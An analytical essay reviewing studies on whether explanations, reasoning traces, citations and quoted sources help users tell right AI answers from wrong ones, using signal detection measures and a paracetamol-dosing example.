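Sources and explanations give readers material to check an answer against, which a confidence rating can't do. A user who asks whether a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol is safe, and is told that it is "because the daily limit is 4,000 mg", might notice that the reason is about a whole day, not one dose. Some researchers have argued that explanations should help users catch wrong answers in this way.

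Evidence against the idea that explanations help people spot errors existed before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge, for example, whether a beer or book review was positive, with advice from an AI model that sometimes came with an explanation. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

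### Acceptance and discrimination

As the first section explained, a display can make people readier to accept answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two effects. It assumes that each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and that the reader accepts those above some threshold. The distance between right and wrong answers on that scale is called d′ ("d-prime"):

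d′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. The average of the two *z* values measures how readily they accept answers in general. The displays in this table are invented.

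| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Informative | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Under signal detection theory's usual assumptions, a d′ of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly argues for separating how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish one case from another. Without that separation, greater acceptance can look like a benefit in itself. In *LLM4Trust*, for example, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat it as an advantage of language models that their step-by-step explanations foster user acceptance.

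Accepting an answer doesn't always mean relying on it, because the user may already have thought the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice. Some experiments therefore ask people for their own judgement first, then count how often they change it after seeing the AI's advice.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets, including Bansal and colleagues' reviews, diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. This gives a d′ of 0.43, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The AI contradicted them correctly in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. So in every 100 cases, people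 ignored about 14 good corrections and accepted fewer than three bad ones.

In those datasets, rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice, although most research on explanations focuses on the latter. The datasets involve advice on narrow tasks such as classifying images and reviews, and a chatbot's fluent prose may be harder to resist. In one dataset, dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. Berger and colleagues hid the advice altogether and had a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person settling any disagreements. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

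### Explanations and links on factual questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment done after the one on hedges. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanatory paragraph written by ChatGPT, some with three links found by Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. The links were real, relevant and generally accurate. Participants could open them but not search elsewhere.

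The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Links made participants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. Explanations made them accept more of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases.

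A negative d′ means participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. With links, participants did slightly better than guessing but still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with no links or explanation, and it also made people accept more right answers. If the rates in the table held for other assistants, links with an explanation would lead to more correct judgements overall than links alone whenever the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, though people would also accept more wrong answers.

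Participants' comments suggest that links affected their decisions in two ways. Forty-five people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when a linked page contradicted it, which is how a source should help. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of the gap may be because more careful people open links. Another 29 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it offered no links. That was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had left links out at random, so whether an answer had links was unrelated to whether it was right.

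The same team had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Participants checked sources 30 times, and in four of those cases still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

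Nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation was an explanation, because it implied that the information came from that source. This participant had confused a source that supports an answer with the source the answer came from, although the cited source could still have been just as useful for checking the answer.

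### Links that raise trust without supporting the answer

Kim and colleagues gave their participants good links. But the audits of answer engines found that many links in real products don't support the claims beside them, and readers who never open a link can't tell which ones do.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. The citations either came from a Google search for pages that matched the answer or were picked at random from the answers to other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Nearly all of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

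According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The paper doesn't test whether that 0.13-point difference could be due to chance. Its one direct comparison covers only random citations that participants had checked by hovering over them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly lower than trust in answers without citations. The main analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The experiment does suggest that people trust answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones.

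Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 people saw real Google AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links raised trust about as much when some were invented or broken as when all were valid. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random citations led to less trust than relevant ones.

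The effect was statistically significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but not for the other six subjects, including vaccines and healthcare. Li and Aral showed some people Google's general description of how its AI search works, including its statement that high-quality web results reduce hallucinations. The description had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

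Both experiments measured trust, and neither tested whether people accepted wrong answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, the text of the answer stayed the same when a link was bad, so trusting it just as much wasn't necessarily an error. But their results, like Kim and colleagues', suggest that seeing links reassures people, even though only those who read the linked pages can use them to catch a mistake.

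### Traces, summaries and arguments for the same answers

Palod and colleagues compared reasoning traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations. They recruited high-school graduates because they would know some science but struggle to solve problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of these problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

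One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, GPT-4o-mini's summary of it, another DeepSeek model's argument for the answer, or that model's arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people. The d′ and readiness values again follow from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Readiness to accept |
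|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw traces and people who saw arguments on both sides judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, whereas a display that was only persuasive would have raised both. These figures don't support the abstract, which describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and two-sided explanations as the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

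Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their results, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with each of the four kinds of explanation.

The experiment is too small to show that any of the displays works, though. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If all these judgements were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two values of d′ would be about 0.5 either way. The true margins are wider, because each person made eight judgements and these aren't independent. Traces beat the bare answer by 0.42 and two-sided explanations beat it by 0.38, so both advantages could be due to chance. The results are a reason to test traces again with more people, but they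 don't support ranking traces below two-sided explanations.

The best display may also depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with the case for and against the answer. Among those who said they already knew the answer, the figures were 80.0%, 63.6% and 61.5%. A long trace, or a case against an answer, might make people doubt something they know. But these subgroups are even smaller, and people sorted themselves into them.

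Traces may have helped people spot errors partly because unconvincing ones led them to doubt the answer. When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. About 56% of the answers in the second group were wrong, compared with 45% in the first, so an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer.

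If so, a summary could remove a useful warning by tidying up the trace. In the paper's sample problem, a difficult integral, the trace applied a rule about symmetrical functions, then included a doubt about whether the rule was always valid and a second working. The summary showed only the rule being applied. The answer was right, so the omission did no harm here. Across the experiment, d′ was lower with summaries than with traces, which fits this explanation, but that difference is also well within the margin of error.

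### Arguments on both sides

The idea of arguing both sides comes partly from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Participants checked facts with the help of explanations from a language model. According to Kim and colleagues, the study had 16 people in each condition and found that explanations increased reliance on the model even when it was wrong.

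An ordinary post-hoc explanation has a weakness as a guide to whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues prompted the model to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong, so readers always saw the best available case for it. If a model can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, readers can't use the quality of its argument to tell which they have been given.

The case against an assistant's answer could include a fact the reader doesn't know. Suppose an assistant says an adult can take two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol a day. The case for this answer is that the total stays within the 4,000 mg daily limit, and the case against it is that an adult should take no more than 1,000 mg at once. A user who knew only about the daily limit would then have a good reason to reject the answer.

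Now suppose the assistant correctly tells a user not to take four tablets at once. The argument for its answer is that four tablets exceed the limit for a single dose, and the argument against is that the total stays within the daily limit. Both statements are still true, but the second gives a user who wants to take four tablets a reason to do so. Showing both sides helps only if the reader can tell which argument settles the question.

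This is difficult when the reader can't judge the arguments. The AI had solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer was a list of mistakes that someone might have made, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting to halve the result. The AI had made none of them, but a reader who couldn't do the integral couldn't tell. That reader would see the same kind of list beside an answer that did contain such a mistake.

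In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw two-sided explanations than when they saw traces. That works well when half the answers are wrong, but less well for a reliable assistant. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, then for every 100 answers, people shown two-sided explanations would reject six or seven more right answers than people shown traces, and catch less than one extra mistake on average. For drug doses, the trade-off might still be worthwhile, since someone who wrongly rejects an answer usually only has to call a pharmacist.

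Other results suggest that encouraging doubt isn't enough. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagrams of the points for and against each medical answer didn't make people more accurate. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced acceptance of bad advice without improving appropriate reliance.

### When an explanation exposes an error

Some explanations contain evidence against the answer they are meant to support. Theta wrongly told participants that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who noticed that 213 million is about half of 430 million could reject the answer without knowing any geography.

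Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Most people therefore accepted an answer even when its own figures refuted it. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected a right answer with a contradictory explanation.

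Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, found low detection rates for errors of omission and suggests that readers may fill in the unstated premise. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more tended to detect fewer errors.

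The paracetamol explanation that mentions only the daily limit has this kind of gap. A reader could check the sum, open the NHS page, find the daily limit there and become more confident in an answer that could hurt them.

The format of the reasoning also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The reasoning appeared in six formats, including a direct answer, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in turn. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning and asked people to find it.

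Participants preferred formats that gave a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also more often flagged sound reasoning as wrong, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it. A product team that chose a layout by asking users what they liked would therefore probably choose one that made mistakes harder to catch.

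The planted errors may have been easier to find than errors the model makes itself. The researchers considered 140 problems, kept the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and then inserted a mistake into otherwise good reasoning. When a model makes its own mistake, the rest of its reasoning may build on the error and look consistent with it. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, which users of an assistant seldom do.

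These results fit a principle that Lim and colleagues take from Fok and Weld, that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. By that standard, an explanation helps someone check an answer more by including something they can test than by being faithful. An unfaithful explanation that mentioned the limit on single doses would help the user with a headache more than a faithful trace that considered only the daily total. People also aren't good at recognising faithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones.

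Developers could make errors easier to see without asking users to reason better. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions in an answer, and placing links above the explanation so that people notice the links first. To help users notice omissions, an assistant could quote the full rule from its source instead of paraphrasing only the part that supports its answer. For example, "no more than 4,000 mg a day" doesn't rule out taking 2,000 mg at once, but the full rule, "one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours", limits each dose to 1,000 mg.

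## Whether people check

Even a full dosing rule helps only readers who check the answer against it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they make this kind of checking easy, and that most explanations don't.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Fok and Weld consider a person who gets a recommendation from an AI system, perhaps with an explanation, and then decides what to do. They want the two together to do better than either would alone. Their argument has four premises:

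1. To do better than both, people have to accept the AI's right answers and catch its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps them do this only if checking the answer with it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't establish whether the answer is right.
4. Many problems have no quick check, whatever the explanation.

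It follows that explanations will seldom make people and AI better together than either is alone.

If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can check the answer by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. Without the route, they would have to solve the maze themselves. An AI's judgement of a film review is harder to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and wrongly calls the review positive. A person would have to read the whole review to find that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Nobody can immediately check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends on future events.

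Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 tasks from published studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people check the answer. People working with the AI did better than either alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation, when they saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. In the other five tasks, the explanation did allow checking, and people working with the AI did better than either alone every time. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results had come out. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, which may have helped for reasons other than checking.

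One objection is that an explanation can expose a bad answer without proving a good one. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld agree that this sometimes helps, but point out that an AI often gives a believable reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the doctor would still have to make the diagnosis without the AI's help.

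Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation is easy to check than that it is faithful. But they concede that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can and can't do. That benefit could be considerable for someone who uses an assistant every day.

Their goal is also very demanding, since a user who knows nothing about medicine might be happy to do only as well as a good assistant. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts accepting one of the AI's rare mistakes as over-reliance, even though accepting its answers is clearly the best policy. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, and by that standard not checking can be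 a good decision.

### When a check is worth the trouble

A check is worth making when

cost of checking < chance that the answer is wrong × loss avoided by finding out

The table applies this to two questions, using invented numbers. Everything is in minutes. A small embarrassment about a film counts as one minute, and two days in hospital count as roughly 3,000.

| Question | Cost of checking | Chance of error | Loss avoided | Expected saving |
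|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this film come out? | 0.5 minutes | 10% | 1 minute | 0.1 minutes |
| Can I take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day? | 2 minutes | 10% | 3,000 minutes | 300 minutes |

Checking the film's date would waste time, but checking the dose is well worth the time it takes. It would be worthwhile even if the assistant got only one in 1,500 such answers wrong, and the newest model in the dosing study wrongly approved about 15% of the doses it should have refused.

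The saving also depends on whether the check would reveal the error. If someone reading the NHS page had only an even chance of noticing the limit on single doses, the expected saving would fall to 150 minutes, which is still a lot. But checking 60 citations in a research report, at two minutes each, would take two hours, and the user may have asked for the report to save that time.

People have to guess the chance of error, and someone who thinks an assistant is never wrong has no reason to make even the easiest check. This may help explain *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a federal court in New York. Biswas and Lin recount that lawyers submitted fictitious judicial decisions generated by an AI system, and that the court sanctioned them in 2023. Lawyers can usually look up a decision in a few minutes, and they know that a false one could damage their client's case and their own careers. Checking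 would have been worth the time at almost any realistic chance of error. One case can't show how often lawyers fail to check, but it shows that training and high stakes don't guarantee that they will.

### What users say after an answer

Chat records show how some users respond when they doubt an answer. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or donated to research. In 368,644 of these, the answer contained something to check and the user's reply engaged with it. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked an authority and 1.33% included a written-out web address, as noted in the first section.

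The first figure, 31.9%, may be too high. Biswas and Lin used software that searched for fixed word patterns, and in a small sample only 67% of its matches were correct. Applying that rate would reduce the figure to about 21%, although the software may also have missed some cases. Either way, answers in these records mentioned authorities far more often than they included an address.

Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers overall. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71% or higher. This level of scepticism appeared in 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. People may check more when errors matter more, but faulty code also tends to fail visibly, so some users may have been reporting errors they ran into rather than checking for them.

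Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" is the quickest check available, taking only a few seconds. But Biswas and Lin point out that it can send the user back to the system that made the claim.

The records don't include clicks, so a user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and carried on would count as having accepted the answer without visible checking. A user who left to check elsewhere and never replied wouldn't appear in the records.

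The records often lack the sources too. The Perplexity and Grok records have fields for them, but the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no direct equivalent. Only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers include a written-out web address, even though citations are central to that product. The 1.33% figure therefore covers only the text saved in the records, and users may have seen many more links on screen.

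### How often people open the sources

Browsing data show more directly whether people check sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

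The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three sources cited in each summary. Pew also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) add in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more". In the same data, they found that people clicked less on pages with a summary even after they controlled for the wording of the search and differences between users, though they don't claim that the summaries caused this.

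In a later experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether AI Overviews cause people to click less, using a browser extension to remove the summaries for some randomly chosen users. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, gives the sample as 1,065 people using Chrome on a desktop computer. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%. Many people would otherwise have opened a page to find the answer rather than to check it, so this doesn't mean that checking fell by 39.8%.

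Chatbot users also rarely visit other sites. A study by a Bocconi University team, reported by PPC Land, found that 5.2% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. In 74.4% of the 56,578 households that used ChatGPT, the researchers identified no clear case of anyone following a link from it in ten months.

Part of the reason is that many ChatGPT answers have no links to follow. According to Search Engine Journal, the analytics company Similarweb estimated that only 6.8% of ChatGPT answers on American desktop computers included citations in May 2026. Similarweb sells tools for tracking visibility in AI products, so its estimate needs some caution. If it is roughly right, people may follow links fairly often when they get them. The Bocconi figure can't show whether they do, because it covers sessions with and without links.

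Links can also be missing when a check would be most valuable. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 cited no sources. The questions for those 327 were nearly twice as long on average as the others, and Overviews were less likely to cite sources as questions became more complex and risky.

People don't necessarily open links even when asked to judge an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, but didn't mention the references. The students were most active with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with hard medical questions, people who saw no uncertainty marks clicked a link on more than half of the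 questions. The studies counted clicks differently, but the gap suggests that people check more when they find a question difficult or important.

Changing where the links appear has had limited effects. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) found that people opened fewer than one full source per round with every layout it tested. Browsing the list of sources made up 32.4% of interactions for people with a sidebar and 19.2% for those who had to expand a hidden panel. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) also found few differences in behaviour between layouts, but a sidebar made people agree more with the claims they read about. A more visible source may therefore persuade people who never read it.

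### Less trust but no more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed evidence would make experts more careful. Its tool splits an assistant's answer into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in research papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. The drafts discussed four papers on Mars missions, and participants could ask an assistant about the papers as they worked. In the simpler interface, clicking on part of an answer showed the exact passage from the paper.

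Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail, rating it 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 (d = 0.44, or a little under half a standard deviation). But they kept about as much of the AI's text. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

after removing common words such as "the". Someone who replaced 50 of the remaining 200 words would score 0.75. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

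This measure records only edits, so it would miss a participant who checked every claim and found nothing to correct. The researchers also didn't measure whether the edits made the text more accurate, so it isn't clear that the extra distrust was useful. Clicks on sources and evidence rose from 8.3 to 12.5 per task, but the increase could also be due to chance.

Time was a big obstacle. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and participants found PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers also excluded 12 people who had finished the study, some for rushing through without using the tools. Excluding people for rushing is reasonable when testing whether a tool works for those who use it, but many people might rush the same way in ordinary use.

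### Making people stop and think

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think harder before they accept an AI's answer. For example, a program might hide its recommendation until the user has written down their own answer. Biswas and Lin cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as evidence that this approach may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort.

Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing can make decisions slower and less satisfying for users. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who see PaperTrail as a cognitive forcing tool, warn that people will avoid or abandon a system that demands too much of them, while a very mild intervention may change nothing. A company that competes for users would have little reason to risk driving them away with a demanding system.

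Forcing people to think about every answer would also waste effort on simple questions like when the film was released. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple links for simple questions and more detailed evidence for complex or controversial ones. An assistant would need to judge how risky a question is as well as how complex, since a question about a drug dose can be simple but dangerous to get wrong.

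### Quoting the passage

An assistant could make checking faster by quoting the relevant sentence from a source beside the claim. In the film example, opening a page and finding the date took 30 seconds, but checking saved only six on average. Reading a quoted sentence might take five seconds, which would make even that check just about worthwhile.

Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer at once because that one sentence settles the question. A quotation would be much less useful for the claim that a film review is positive, or for a conclusion that combines four papers.

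None of the studies above compared quoted passages with links to whole pages. The simpler interface in the PaperTrail study already showed exact passages, so that experiment can't show whether quoting them helps. But students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people are more willing to make a quick check than a longer one.

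A language model can misquote a page, so software should copy the passage directly and confirm that it matches the original. The quotation should include any exceptions stated nearby and link to the full page. Even an accurate quotation may reassure people who don't read it, just as links reassure people who don't open them.

People need more than one quotation to check some answers. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is closest. If the AI draws a route to one exit, people can see that the exit is reachable, but they need to see the shortest route to each exit to know whether it chose the closest. Likewise, an assistant that recommends the cheapest of three mortgages should quote the total cost of each.
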